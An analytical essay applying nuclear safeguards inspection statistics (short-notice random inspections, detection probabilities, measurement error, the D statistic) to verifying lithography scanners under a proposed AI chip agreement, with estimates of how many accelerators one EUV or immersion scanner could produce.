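Trials in Canada and South Korea tested a zone approach, in which inspectors treat a group of plants and reactors as one unit and check all their inventories at nearly the same time. Transfers within the group then matter less, so inspectors can avoid checking them, and a plant can't hide a shortage by borrowing material from another member of the group.

The Canadian trial lasted four years and covered a large number of reactors and four plants that handled loose uranium. Verifying the flows between these facilities would have taken 250 to 1,000 inspector-days a year, while the simultaneous inventories added eight. When the inventory dates could not coincide, temporary measures, including unannounced inspections, covered the gaps. In South Korea in 1989, inspectors applied the zone approach to one fuel plant and the eight reactors it supplied, which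 effectively halved the inspection effort at the plant.

It is hard to coordinate many sites to stop and count at the same time, though, and only two of the Korean reactors had fresh fuel in stock. Under the IAEA glossary, SNRIs can now replace simultaneous inspections at fuel plants.

### What the Westinghouse sample could have detected

At a typical visit, about 24 of the roughly 160 assemblies in the plant were within the planned residence time. Inspectors measured about five of these. About three got an attributes test with a gamma-ray detector, and about two got a variables test with a neutron collar, which fits around an assembly and helps determine how much uranium-235 it contains. Over eight visits, inspectors measured about 40 assemblies out of 1,000.

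Suppose that five of the 1,000 had been dummies, the number that the diverter needed in the earlier example of the fuel store. If every assembly was equally likely to be in the sample, and a check always exposed a dummy, the chance that inspectors would have found at least one is

1 − (1 − 40/1,000)^5 = 0.18

or 18%. This is slightly below the IAEA's low verification level of 20%, which would have required 44 checks. The medium level would have required 130, or about 16 per visit. The high level would have required 370, which was impossible, because only about 192 assemblies (8 × 24) were within their residence time during the eight visits.

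The calculation also assumes that the dummies are scattered at random over the six months. A careful diverter would do better to bunch them. If he finished all five on the same day, either all or none of them would be within their residence time at an inspection, and the chance of an inspection during that time was only about 19% (192 out of 1,000). If one did occur then, checking five of the 24 assemblies would have had a 73% chance of including a dummy. The overall chance of detection is the product of the two, 14%.

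Measuring more assemblies per visit would have helped much less against bunching than against scattered dummies. The table compares the two cases, again assuming that a check always exposes a dummy.

| Assemblies measured per visit | Detection probability, five scattered dummies | Detection probability, five dummies finished on one day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 14% |
| 24 (all within their residence time) | 66% | 19% |

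Bunching a theft into a short period helps the thief, unlike splitting it between strata, because inspectors do not sample every week. Inspectors can counter this only by coming more often or getting the plant to hold its fuel for longer.

A diverter could also move the dummies out of the plant quickly. With eight random arrival dates in the 184 days from March to August, an assembly that stayed for seven days had about a 30% chance of being there when inspectors arrived. The chance fell to 17% for a four-day stay and 4% for a one-day stay. The average residence time is therefore a poor measure of security, which depends on the shortest stay the operator can arrange without arousing suspicion.

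The trial tested whether the procedures worked, and a sample of five per visit was enough for that. Fishbone and colleagues argue that short-notice random inspections are significantly more effective than the same number of scheduled inspections that leave part of the flow uncovered, even if the detection probability is small. This is because an operator who knows the schedule can falsify items between visits at no risk. But the trial does not show that eight visits and 40 measurements would reliably catch a diversion.

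### More visits or longer waits

Real plants receive and ship material at varying rates. *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations* (Lu, Teichmann and Lu, 1994) calculates what random inspections could achieve with realistic delivery schedules and residence times, and compares them with existing inspection strategies. Sanborn and Lu describe the outcome as a trade-off between residence times, the expected number of inspections and the detection probability.

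Boyer and colleagues put numbers on this trade-off for an enrichment plant, using two methods. One comes from Nishimura, of the Japanese company Nuclear Fuel Industries, and treats the falsified items as scattered through the flow. If a check always exposes a falsified item, the detection probability is

P = 1 − (1 − p × n/m)^(m × k)

Here p is the share of items that the operator has falsified, m is the number of items available at each inspection, n is the number that inspectors check, and k is the number of inspections. For the Westinghouse trial, with p = 0.005, m = 24, n = 5 and k = 8, the formula gives 18%, the same as the simpler calculation.

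The other method, from Gordon and Sanborn, assumes that the operator falsifies several cylinders in a row. It is therefore closer to the case of the diverter who bunches the dummies together. In simplified form,

P ≈ G × N × W/365

where N is the number of inspections a year and W is the number of days in which an inspection could catch at least one falsified cylinder. W is roughly the residence time plus the time it takes to fill or empty the falsified cylinders and the length of the inspection. G is the chance that inspectors select a falsified cylinder if one is on site. The approximation works only while N × W is less than a year, because otherwise the periods that the inspections cover would have to overlap.

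The goal was a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year. Boyer and colleagues found four combinations that would come close to it:

| SNRIs per year | Residence time | Inspections × residence time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 192 days |
| 10 | 20 days | 200 days |
| 14 | 14 days | 196 days |
| 18 | 11 days | 198 days |

The last column, which is not in their paper, is almost constant. In each case, the inspections together cover a little over half the year's production, so halving the residence time roughly doubles the number of inspections the IAEA has to make. Even with that coverage, inspectors have to measure enough cylinders to have, in most of the calculations, a 60% to 80% chance of selecting a falsified one that is on site.

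Operators would dislike holding cylinders for 32 days, and the IAEA would dislike travelling to one plant 18 times a year. Boyer and colleagues suggest 10 to 14 inspections a year as a reasonable compromise. The scheme in use when they wrote had 11 scheduled interim inspections and one full inventory check, with a nominal holding time of 30 days.

The Westinghouse trial fell well short of this standard. Its eight inspections in six months correspond to 16 a year, which would cover 112 days' production with a residence time of seven days, or 64 with four. To cover 196 days, the IAEA would have needed 28 inspections a year with a residence time of seven days, or 49 with four. These figures are rough because they apply a result for cylinders at an enrichment plant to assemblies at a fuel plant. They suggest that a plant that cannot hold its products for more than a few days needs an inspection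 every week or two.

### Use since the trials

SNRIs moved from trials into regular use. Kumakura reports in *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* that Japan's low-enriched fuel plants operate under SNRIs with a mailbox. The number and timing of inspections come from a sampling frame of possible inspection dates and the residence times of all items in the flow.

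Kumakura argues for fewer inspections because the IAEA has to devote more of its effort to plutonium and to the search for undeclared activities, and because the usual calculation leaves out deterrence. An operator who never knows when inspectors will come may decide not to cheat even if the chance of detection is modest. Kumakura uses a model from game theory, the inspector leadership game, in which the inspectorate commits to a strategy in advance and the operator responds. Whether deterrence justifies fewer inspections depends on how much operators fear getting caught. The field trials could not measure that, because the operators had volunteered and had no diversion to hide.

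According to the IAEA's 2017 design guide, short-notice random inspections have become typical for verifying receipts at plants that use natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. The operator normally reports receipts and shipments on the day they happen, which is faster than for most of the entries at Westinghouse. The operator also keeps incoming material for an agreed minimum time before using it, so the plant needs enough separate storage space. When inspectors arrive, they tell the operator which items they have selected. The mailbox can now be an email address that the IAEA controls instead of a sealed computer at the plant.

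The IAEA glossary describes SNRIs at fuel plants as providing "100% verification coverage" of domestic transfers. This means that every item has a chance of being selected, not that inspectors measure every item. That chance can be small, as the Westinghouse figures show. The coverage also holds only while operators respect the residence time and keep their declarations up to date.

Safeguards are stricter at plants that make mixed-oxide fuel because this fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. According to the IAEA design guide, inspectors are expected to check the inventory there as often as monthly or, under some conditions, to make random interim inspections several times a year instead. These plants are also expected to make greater use of seals, cameras and unattended instruments for monitoring between visits.

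## What can measuring a scanner reveal that counting it cannot?

Inspectors who only counted scanners would miss a stripped machine or undeclared output. To find either, they need a closer check, often a measurement, and measurements are sometimes wrong.

The IAEA glossary distinguishes three sizes of defect: gross, where all or most of the declared material is missing; partial, where some fraction of it remains; and bias, where only a small fraction is missing. Applied to scanners, an empty shell would be a gross defect and a machine without some of its modules a partial one. The same scale works for output. A scanner that the owner declares idle but runs all month is a gross defect, while one that prints slightly more wafers than declared is a bias defect.

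### Selecting a defect and recognising it

Annadevula and colleagues (2022) work through a small example in the bulletin of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research. A store has ten items, eight genuine and two defective. The inspectors' instrument always detects the first defective item, detects the second one half the time, and never raises an alarm over a genuine item.

If inspectors measure one item at random, they have a one in ten chance of drawing each defect. The detection probability is

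1/10 × 1 + 1/10 × 0.5 = 0.15

or 15%, although the selection probability is 20%.

With two measurements, there are 45 possible pairs of items. In 28 of them, both items are genuine, so the inspectors find nothing. Eight pairs combine the second defect with a genuine item, and the instrument misses the defect in half of those cases. The other nine pairs include the first defect, which the inspectors always detect. The chance of detecting neither defect is therefore (28 + 8 × 0.5)/45 = 0.711, so the detection probability is 28.9%, compared with a selection probability of 37.8%.

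Listing every outcome soon becomes impractical as the number of measurements and kinds of defect grows. Annadevula and colleagues therefore simulate thousands of inspections and average the results. Their simulation gave 14.8% and 28.7% for the two cases.

A shortcut works when all D defects are equally hard to recognise. If p is the identification probability, and inspectors check n of N items, the chance of missing every defect is roughly

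β ≈ (1 − p × n/N)^D

This is the relation behind the IAEA's sample-size formula, with the share of items checked multiplied by the identification probability, p. Halving p therefore lowers the detection probability as much as halving the sample would. In the store of 160 fuel assemblies with five dummies, 60 perfect checks gave a detection probability of about 90%. If checking a dummy exposed it only half the time, the detection probability would be about 65%.

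### A diverter who knows the instruments

The identification probability depends on how much the diverter takes from each item, so he can choose an amount that the instruments tend to miss. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) calculates how this affects a sampling plan.

Their pond holds 2,500 used fuel assemblies from a boiling-water reactor. Each assembly has 96 fuel pins and contains 2 kg of plutonium, so a diverter who wants 8 kg can empty four assemblies or take a few pins from each of many. Inspectors have three instruments:

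- A hand-held viewer shows the blue glow that used fuel gives off under water. It takes an experienced inspector about three seconds per assembly and recognises a defect only if all the pins are gone.
- A digital version takes one or two minutes and recognises a defect if at least 30% of the pins are gone.
- A gamma-ray scanner builds up an image of the pins. It takes seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly into place, and recognises the loss of a single pin.

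Suppose the inspectors measure 10 assemblies with the viewer, 65 with the digital device and 25 with the gamma-ray scanner, 100 in all. The table gives the detection probability for four diversion strategies. Krieger and colleagues report the figure for 28 pins, and the other three follow from their formula.

| Pins taken per assembly | Assemblies the diverter needs | Measurements that could recognise the defect | Detection probability |
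|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | more than 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 96 (all) | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The diverter's best choice is to take 28 of the 96 pins in each assembly, because the digital device misses that loss of just under 30%. That leaves only 25 useful measurements. Taking one more pin from each assembly would triple the diverter's chance of getting caught.

To reach a 90% detection probability against every strategy, the inspectors would need 172 measurements with the viewer, 543 with the digital device and 379 with the gamma-ray scanner. That would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours of measuring, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. Reaching 50% would take 17 hours.

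In nested plans of this kind, inspectors divide the sample among two or three methods and use the most precise method as little as possible. They first work out how many gamma-ray measurements they need to catch a diverter who takes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. Those measurements would also catch larger losses, so inspectors then add only as many digital measurements as they need against a diverter who takes 95 pins from each of five assemblies, and use the viewer for what remains.

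The middle instrument saves a great deal of work. In another of their examples, a pond holds 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, and a 90% plan needs 1,072 gamma-ray measurements without the digital device and 560 with it. Using the viewer on 1,980 assemblies and the gamma-ray scanner on the other 20 would cover the whole pond but give a detection probability of only about 3%, because the viewer cannot recognise a partial defect.

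Krieger and colleagues took their three detection limits from field trials, but treated each as a sharp cut-off. They also left out diverters who replace the missing pins with dummies that give a similar signal. The detection probabilities could be lower against such a diverter.

### Measurement error and false alarms

Real instruments rarely have sharp cut-offs. If an operator declares 18 kg of uranium-235 in an assembly and an inspector measures 17.5 kg, the missing half kilogram may be a diversion or an error in either measurement. A check that compares a measured amount with a declared one is called a variables test.

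Measurement error can be random or systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so inspectors can reduce it by averaging many measurements. Systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated instrument, stays the same throughout a series, so averaging does not reduce it.

Inspectors therefore set an alarm threshold and investigate only differences that exceed it. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes a common rule that sets the threshold at three standard deviations of the difference between the two measurements. The standard deviation has to include both the operator's and the inspector's random and systematic errors.

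If the errors follow a normal distribution, a correctly declared item produces a difference of more than three standard deviations, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time. With a lower threshold, inspectors can detect smaller diversions but will falsely accuse more honest operators. The IAEA glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false alarm probability.

These rates are correct only if inspectors know how large the errors are. They usually have to estimate the errors from past inspections, as Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. In a test for losses only, a threshold of 1.65 standard deviations should produce false alarms 5% of the time. But if the estimate comes from three inspections with ten comparisons each, and the random and systematic errors are equally large, there is only a 38% chance that the true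 rate is 5% or less. To be 99% sure of that, inspectors would have to raise the threshold to 2.94 standard deviations, or to 4.23 if the systematic error is four times the random error. A new inspectorate, with no history of measurements, would have to start with high thresholds.

Adding up the known causes of error cannot replace experience. Alique and colleagues, also writing in the ESARDA bulletin, warn that this method usually understates the total error because some causes are unknown. They cite one calculation in which it made the uncertainty in a plant's material balance 71 times smaller than the figure based on international target values. Thresholds based on the smaller figure would produce constant false alarms.

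Systematic errors can also look like diversions. Branger and colleagues report in the same bulletin that IAEA inspectors found used fuel whose glow consistently differed from predictions. The predictions had left out light that electrons from radioactive decay produce directly in the water. This light made up 10% to 40% of the total for these assemblies. Once the researchers included it, the typical deviation fell from 20.7% to 11.6%.

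### Estimating a total from small differences

Inspectors can use a measured difference in two ways. They can check only whether it exceeds the threshold and pass or fail the item, which the IAEA glossary calls a variables test in attribute mode. Or they can keep the size of every difference, including those below the threshold, and use them to estimate how much is missing from the whole stratum.

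The estimate is the D statistic:

D = N × (average of declared amount − measured amount)

Here N is the number of items in the stratum, and inspectors take the average over the items they measured. If random errors have standard deviation σR and systematic errors σS, and inspectors measure n items, the standard deviation of D is

σD = N × √(σR²/n + σS²)

A larger sample reduces the first term under the root but leaves the second unchanged.

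In the earlier example, a store holds 160 assemblies with 18 kg of uranium-235 each. Suppose the diverter takes half a kilogram from every assembly, 80 kg in all, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors measure 40 assemblies, with an assumed random error of 0.9 kg and no systematic error. The alarm threshold for a single assembly is three standard deviations, or 2.7 kg, so each one measured has less than a 1% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm among the 40 is about 25%.

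The D statistic does much better. Its standard deviation is 23 kg and its threshold is 68 kg, which gives a 70% chance of detecting the missing 80 kg. A systematic error of just 0.2 kg per assembly would raise the threshold to 118 kg and cut the detection probability to 17%. Measuring all 160 assemblies would raise that probability only to 26%.

Burr and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated stratum of 200 items, 30 of which were measured. With 20 falsified items, single-item tests and the D statistic each had a 17% chance of detecting the diversion. With 40, the chance fell to 6% for single-item tests and 14% for the D statistic. These chances are low because the simulated measurement errors were large.

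IAEA sampling plans normally assume item-by-item tests. The D statistic is better at finding bias defects, so *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the D statistic* examines plans that combine the two and whether they would let inspectors use smaller samples.

### What a scanner records

Checks of serial numbers and seals are attributes tests. Inspectors could also ask the fab to print a test pattern while they watch, which a dummy scanner could not do. None of these checks shows how much a working scanner has printed.

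Inspectors would need usage records for that. Fabs and their suppliers already keep several kinds, for reasons unrelated to arms control. Engineers use exposure logs to trace faults in finished wafers, and suppliers use pulse counts to decide when to replace worn laser parts.

| Record | What it shows | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure log in the scanner | Wafers exposed, masks, settings and times | Delete or edit entries |
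| Pulse count in the light source | How much the source has fired | Replace the source or its counter |
| Operating hours | Time spent exposing, idle or under repair | Record production as maintenance |
| The fab's production system | The route of each batch of wafers | Leave batches out |

The owner controls most of these records, and they have never been tested against an owner who wanted to deceive an inspector. The fab's production system is the least trustworthy, since staff can alter it without touching the scanner. A pulse counter inside a sealed light source would be harder to falsify, especially if the supplier kept a separate record of each replacement. The best evidence would come from a counter that inspectors had installed and sealed themselves.

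Even then, inspectors would have to confirm that the reading came from that counter and that nobody had changed it on the way. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. *Spent Fuel NDA Project* (Baldwin, 2014) discusses data authentication for instruments that measure used fuel.

Comparing records makes falsification harder, because an owner who deletes 10,000 wafers from the exposure log also has to account for the light used to print them. But the comparison is not exact. Suppose a laser fires 6,000 pulses a second, each field (the area printed in one pass) takes 0.05 seconds, and a wafer has 100 fields. The laser then fires 30,000 pulses per wafer. If the fab moves to a layer that needs 0.055 seconds per field, the number of pulses per logged wafer rises by 10%, just as it would if the fab secretly printed 10% more wafers. Inspectors would need the exposure settings to tell the two apart.

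Fabs also expose test wafers, and they strip and reprint wafers whose pattern came out wrong. A declaration of finished wafers alone would therefore always fall short of the scanner's count. Fabs would have to declare test exposures and reprints separately, and a violator could hide undeclared production among them.

A major advantage of cumulative counters is that the evidence lasts. Inspectors who arrive a month after undeclared production can still find the extra pulses, unless someone has reset or replaced the counter. The IAEA calls the time that evidence of a violation stays detectable its persistence time, which is long in this case.

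Counts of wafers, pulses and hours measure only volume. A fab that declared phone processors but printed AI processors, using the same number of exposures, would pass all of these tests. To detect the substitution, inspectors would have to check which masks the scanner used and what patterns they carried, or examine the wafers.

### A fab that diverts a tenth of its output

Consider one fab from the model fleet, with 20 scanners, that uses 10% of their combined output for undeclared chips. That is the work of two scanners. Inspectors draw five scanners at random and compare each one's exposure count with the fab's declaration. All the values below are assumptions:

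- Each scanner really makes 100,000 exposures between inspections, counting a wafer again each time it returns for another layer.
- Random error, from causes such as unrecorded reprints, has a standard deviation of 4% of a scanner's output.
- Systematic error, which affects all the fab's scanners equally, has a standard deviation of 2%.
- Both errors follow a normal distribution, and inspectors know their size.
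- An alarm needs an excess over the declared count of more than three standard deviations.
- The counters are genuine.

Inspectors here look for more output than declared, whereas in nuclear safeguards they look for less material.

Suppose that the fab takes a tenth from every scanner, declaring 90,000 exposures for each. The combined standard deviation for one scanner is √(4² + 2²) = 4.5%, so the threshold is 13.4%. An excess of 10% is below it, and a scanner raises an alarm only if the errors happen to push the difference up. The identification probability is 22%. With five scanners, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. (It would be 72% if the errors were independent, but the scanners share the systematic error.)

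The average of the five differences, which is the D statistic divided by the number of scanners, has a standard deviation of √(4²/5 + 2²) = 2.7%. Its threshold is 8.0%, and the detection probability is 77%.

The fab could instead concentrate the diversion in fewer machines. The table compares four ways to divert the same total.

| Scanners used for the diversion | Share of each one's output | Detection by testing each scanner | Detection by the D statistic |
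|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| 10 | 20% | 97% | 66% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% | 77% |

If inspectors check only five scanners, the fab's best strategy is to declare two machines idle and run them full-time. Measuring either machine would expose this, but there is a 55% chance that inspectors select neither, the same as for the two missing scanners in the first example. Under a nested plan, inspectors could take a quick counter reading from all 20 scanners, good enough to recognise an excess of half the output or more, and analyse five in detail. Of the four strategies in the table, the fab's best would then be to take a tenth of every scanner's output, and the lowest detection probability would rise from 45% to 77%.

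Lowering the alarm threshold would also improve detection, but it would cause more false alarms. If inspectors accepted a 1% false alarm probability for each fab's D statistic, they would detect the evenly spread diversion 92% of the time. At 5%, they would detect it 98% of the time. In a round of inspections covering all 250 fabs in the model fleet, these settings would produce an average of 2.5 and 12.5 false alarms even if there were no diversion, compared with about one every three rounds at the three-standard-deviation threshold. Each false alarm could lead to a search through a company's production records and a dispute between governments.

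Inspectors would usually miss smaller diversions. If the fab diverted 3% from every scanner, inspectors who measured all 20 would have a 5% chance of detecting it with the three-standard-deviation threshold. The shared systematic error is the main obstacle, so inspectors would gain more from better declarations of test wafers, reprints and exposure settings than from measuring more machines.

The fab can also influence the size of the errors. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) considers a diverter of nuclear material who inflates his own random error to hide small falsifications. A fab could do this by recording reprints carelessly. If the random error doubled to 8% and the inspectors widened their threshold to match, the D statistic from five scanners would detect the evenly spread 10% diversion only 29% of the time. To restore the detection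 rate to 77%, inspectors would have to measure all 20 scanners. An agreement could discourage this by limiting how far records may vary and requiring extra measurements at any fab that exceeds the limit.

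## How many scanners would a violator need?

Inspectors cannot calculate D, the number of scanners that a violator has to falsify, until the parties agree on a goal quantity. Because a scanner matters only for the chips it prints, negotiators would first choose a yearly number of AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) large enough to matter, then calculate how many scanners it would take to print them.

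### How many accelerators would matter?

Under a strict agreement, even a few scanners might matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and to allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in about a month.

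A goal of 1,000 accelerators makes little sense, however, while many more are unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Hundreds of thousands to millions of these have no known owner. A violator could find 1,000 accelerators in that stock far more easily than it could set up a secret production line.

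A goal of 1 million H100-equivalents would be too lax. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, so another million would increase that total by half.

The main calculations here therefore use 100,000 H100-equivalents a year as an illustrative figure. States might prefer 10,000 if they had already located nearly all existing chips.

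### A production line with EUV

The yearly output of one scanner is

accelerators = (wafers per hour × 8,760 × uptime ÷ passes per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

A pass is one trip of a wafer through the scanner, which prints one pattern across the whole wafer. A die is a single piece of circuitry cut from the finished wafer, and the yield is the share of dies that work.

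ASML's NXE:3800E EUV scanner is rated at more than 220 wafers an hour and its predecessor at 160, according to van Gerven, a journalist who covers ASML. Both figures are for a dose (the light energy per unit of wafer area) of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Layers that need a higher dose take longer.

Production is much slower. Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a scanner processes 75 wafers an hour with 90% uptime, or 590,000 passes a year. This is close to an older ASML rule of thumb, cited by Chen in *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, that one EUV scanner per layer supports 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 passes a year. Uptime has less effect than speed. ASML's average uptime in 2019 was about 75%, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, and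 using that figure would lower Patel's result by only a sixth.

Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* gives a lower figure for the memory maker SK hynix. If 20 scanners print five EUV layers on 100,000 wafers a month, each makes 300,000 passes a year. The company's plans would require that rate, but the scanners may be able to do more.

The number of passes per wafer depends on the process generation. Chipmakers call successive generations 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm, although the names no longer match any one dimension on the chip. A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV, according to Patel. Live in the Future gives a little over 10 EUV layers for TSMC's 5 nm process and about 25 for one version of its 3 nm process.

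With 20 passes per wafer, one scanner can print about 30,000 wafers a year. Suppose each accelerator has one 800 mm² die, about the size of the H100's and close to the 858 mm² that an EUV scanner can print in one exposure. A 300 mm wafer holds about 64 such dies. If half of them work, the scanner prints enough for about 950,000 accelerators a year. Counting each accelerator as one H100-equivalent is cautious, because the H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process.

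At that rate, 100,000 accelerators take 39 days of one scanner's time, and 1,000 take about nine hours.

Patel's figures also allow a rough check that includes memory chips. He calculates that 3.5 EUV scanners can supply the chips for a gigawatt of data centres in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 290,000 per scanner per year. The true figure should be higher, since newer accelerators do more computing per watt than the H100.

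The other 50 masks need DUV scanners, which would have to make about 1.5 million passes a year to keep up with the EUV scanner. Two scanners could do this at the working speed assumed below for immersion scanners.

### A production line without EUV

A fab with only DUV scanners must use multiple patterning. At 7 nm this can take 34 patterning steps, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute count more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip and say that about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each. Dry scanners can print some of the coarser layers. The central case here assumes 60 immersion passes per wafer, within a range of 34 to 100.

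Immersion scanners are faster than EUV scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres give rated speeds of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for a common model, and a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year. The central case assumes half that ceiling because EUV scanners run well below their rated speed.

This estimate uses the Ascend 910C, an accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, as its example chip. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, and a wafer holds about 80 such dies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100.

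Yield is the most uncertain input. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for the 5 nm process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The central case uses a 30% yield for 7 nm. At that yield, the 20,000 wafers that one immersion scanner could print in a year would contain 480,000 working dies, enough for 240,000 accelerators, or about 140,000 H100-equivalents.

The table gives a range for each line. The low and high cases set all inputs to their least or most favourable values at once, so the true value probably lies well inside the range.

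| Per scanner | EUV: low | EUV: central | EUV: high | Immersion: low | Immersion: central | Immersion: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a year | 300,000 | 590,000 | 1.7 million | 800,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Passes per wafer | 25 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 34 |
| Wafers a year | 12,000 | 30,000 | 170,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 71,000 |
| Yield | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
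| H100-equivalents a year | 150,000 | 950,000 | 8.9 million | 38,000 | 140,000 | 850,000 |

For EUV scanners, working speed matters most because it varies almost sixfold between the low and high cases, while yield varies fourfold. For immersion scanners, speed, passes and yield matter about equally, each changing the result by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

A violator can raise its yield by making smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each instead of 665 mm², probably for this reason. If flaws are spread evenly over the wafer, the share of dies that work falls exponentially with die area. A process that yields 30% for the larger die would yield 48% for the smaller one. Since a wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, it would produce 69 working dies instead of 24. Each smaller die is less powerful, but the 69 together contain 74% more usable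 silicon than the 24 larger ones.

### How does this compare with production in China?

China is the best test of the immersion estimate because it has to make AI chips without EUV. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) told a US House subcommittee that China depends on ASML's immersion scanners for all its advanced AI chip production, including the memory.

Sales of finished accelerators are a poor measure of scanner output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 accelerators, but many of these used dies from a stockpile of more than 2.9 million that TSMC had made in breach of US export controls.

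Wafer numbers are more useful. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the newspaper Nikkei, fewer than 20,000 wafers for all of China, presumably also per month. The gap may partly reflect a difference between capacity and actual output.

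These quantities would occupy 27 and 12 immersion scanners in the central case, and 68 and 30 in the low case. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 such scanners in 2024 alone and own several hundred. Either estimate of wafer output is therefore compatible with the calculation. But nobody has published how many scanners SMIC uses for AI chips, so the comparison cannot show which case is closest.

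In a similar calculation, Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 scanners could support several million 7 nm-class wafers, compared with 1.8 million in the central case here. They also report that Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies. Making that many would take four scanners in the central case and 13 in the low one. Some of the target may be older stock, because Huawei's projections include dies already in its inventory, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the IEEE ComSoc technology blog.

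DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT accelerators in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If each wafer yields 69 working dies, one immersion scanner could print all the dies for that data centre in about three months.

China makes few AI chips even though so few scanners would be enough. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the American think tank IAPS, puts China's expected output for 2026 at 1–2% of US companies' output. One reason is that most of China's immersion scanners print other things. Another is that memory is in short supply. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. In September 2026, The Straits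 Times reported that limited production capacity was still preventing Huawei from meeting demand, and that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components.

Yields on newer processes could also be worse than the table assumes. SemiAnalysis took apart a phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, and found that N+3 packs in circuits about as densely as TSMC's comparable process but needs far more multiple patterning. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judges N+3 unsuitable for data-centre accelerators because their much larger dies would have low yields. At a 5% yield, one immersion scanner in the central case would print 24,000 H100-equivalents a year, so a violator would need five to reach the goal of 100,000.

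### What else would a secret fab need?

A scanner can't make chips without the rest of the fab. Making an advanced chip takes dozens of different machines, according to IAPS, and a new fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion. Multiple patterning requires more equipment, because the fab must deposit, etch, clean and inspect more layers for each extra exposure, as SemiAnalysis explains.

Moving the scanner would be difficult. ASML takes each new EUV scanner apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, then rebuilds and tests it. Patel says this takes many months. A violator would have to do the same in secret, probably without ASML's engineers.

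The scanner would then need upkeep. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site in China. Dassen reports in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading machines in 2025. That is more than €1 million for every lithography machine it has in the field.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because they would have to be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to hold in the coming years, but less firmly if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

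These obstacles make a secret fab less likely and easier to find by other means. But D rises only if the violator has to take more declared scanners, so difficulty in obtaining other equipment, such as an etching machine, does not raise it.

A violator has some reasons to take more than one scanner. A secret EUV line also needs about two DUV scanners, which inspectors might notice are missing from other strata. If the violator cannot buy memory, it has to print that too. Patel's figures suggest that memory and supporting chips account for almost half of the EUV passes needed to make the chips for an AI data centre, but even so, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take only about a third of one EUV scanner's time. A spare is useful if a scanner breaks down, though a violator that needs an EUV scanner for 39 days a year has time for long repairs.

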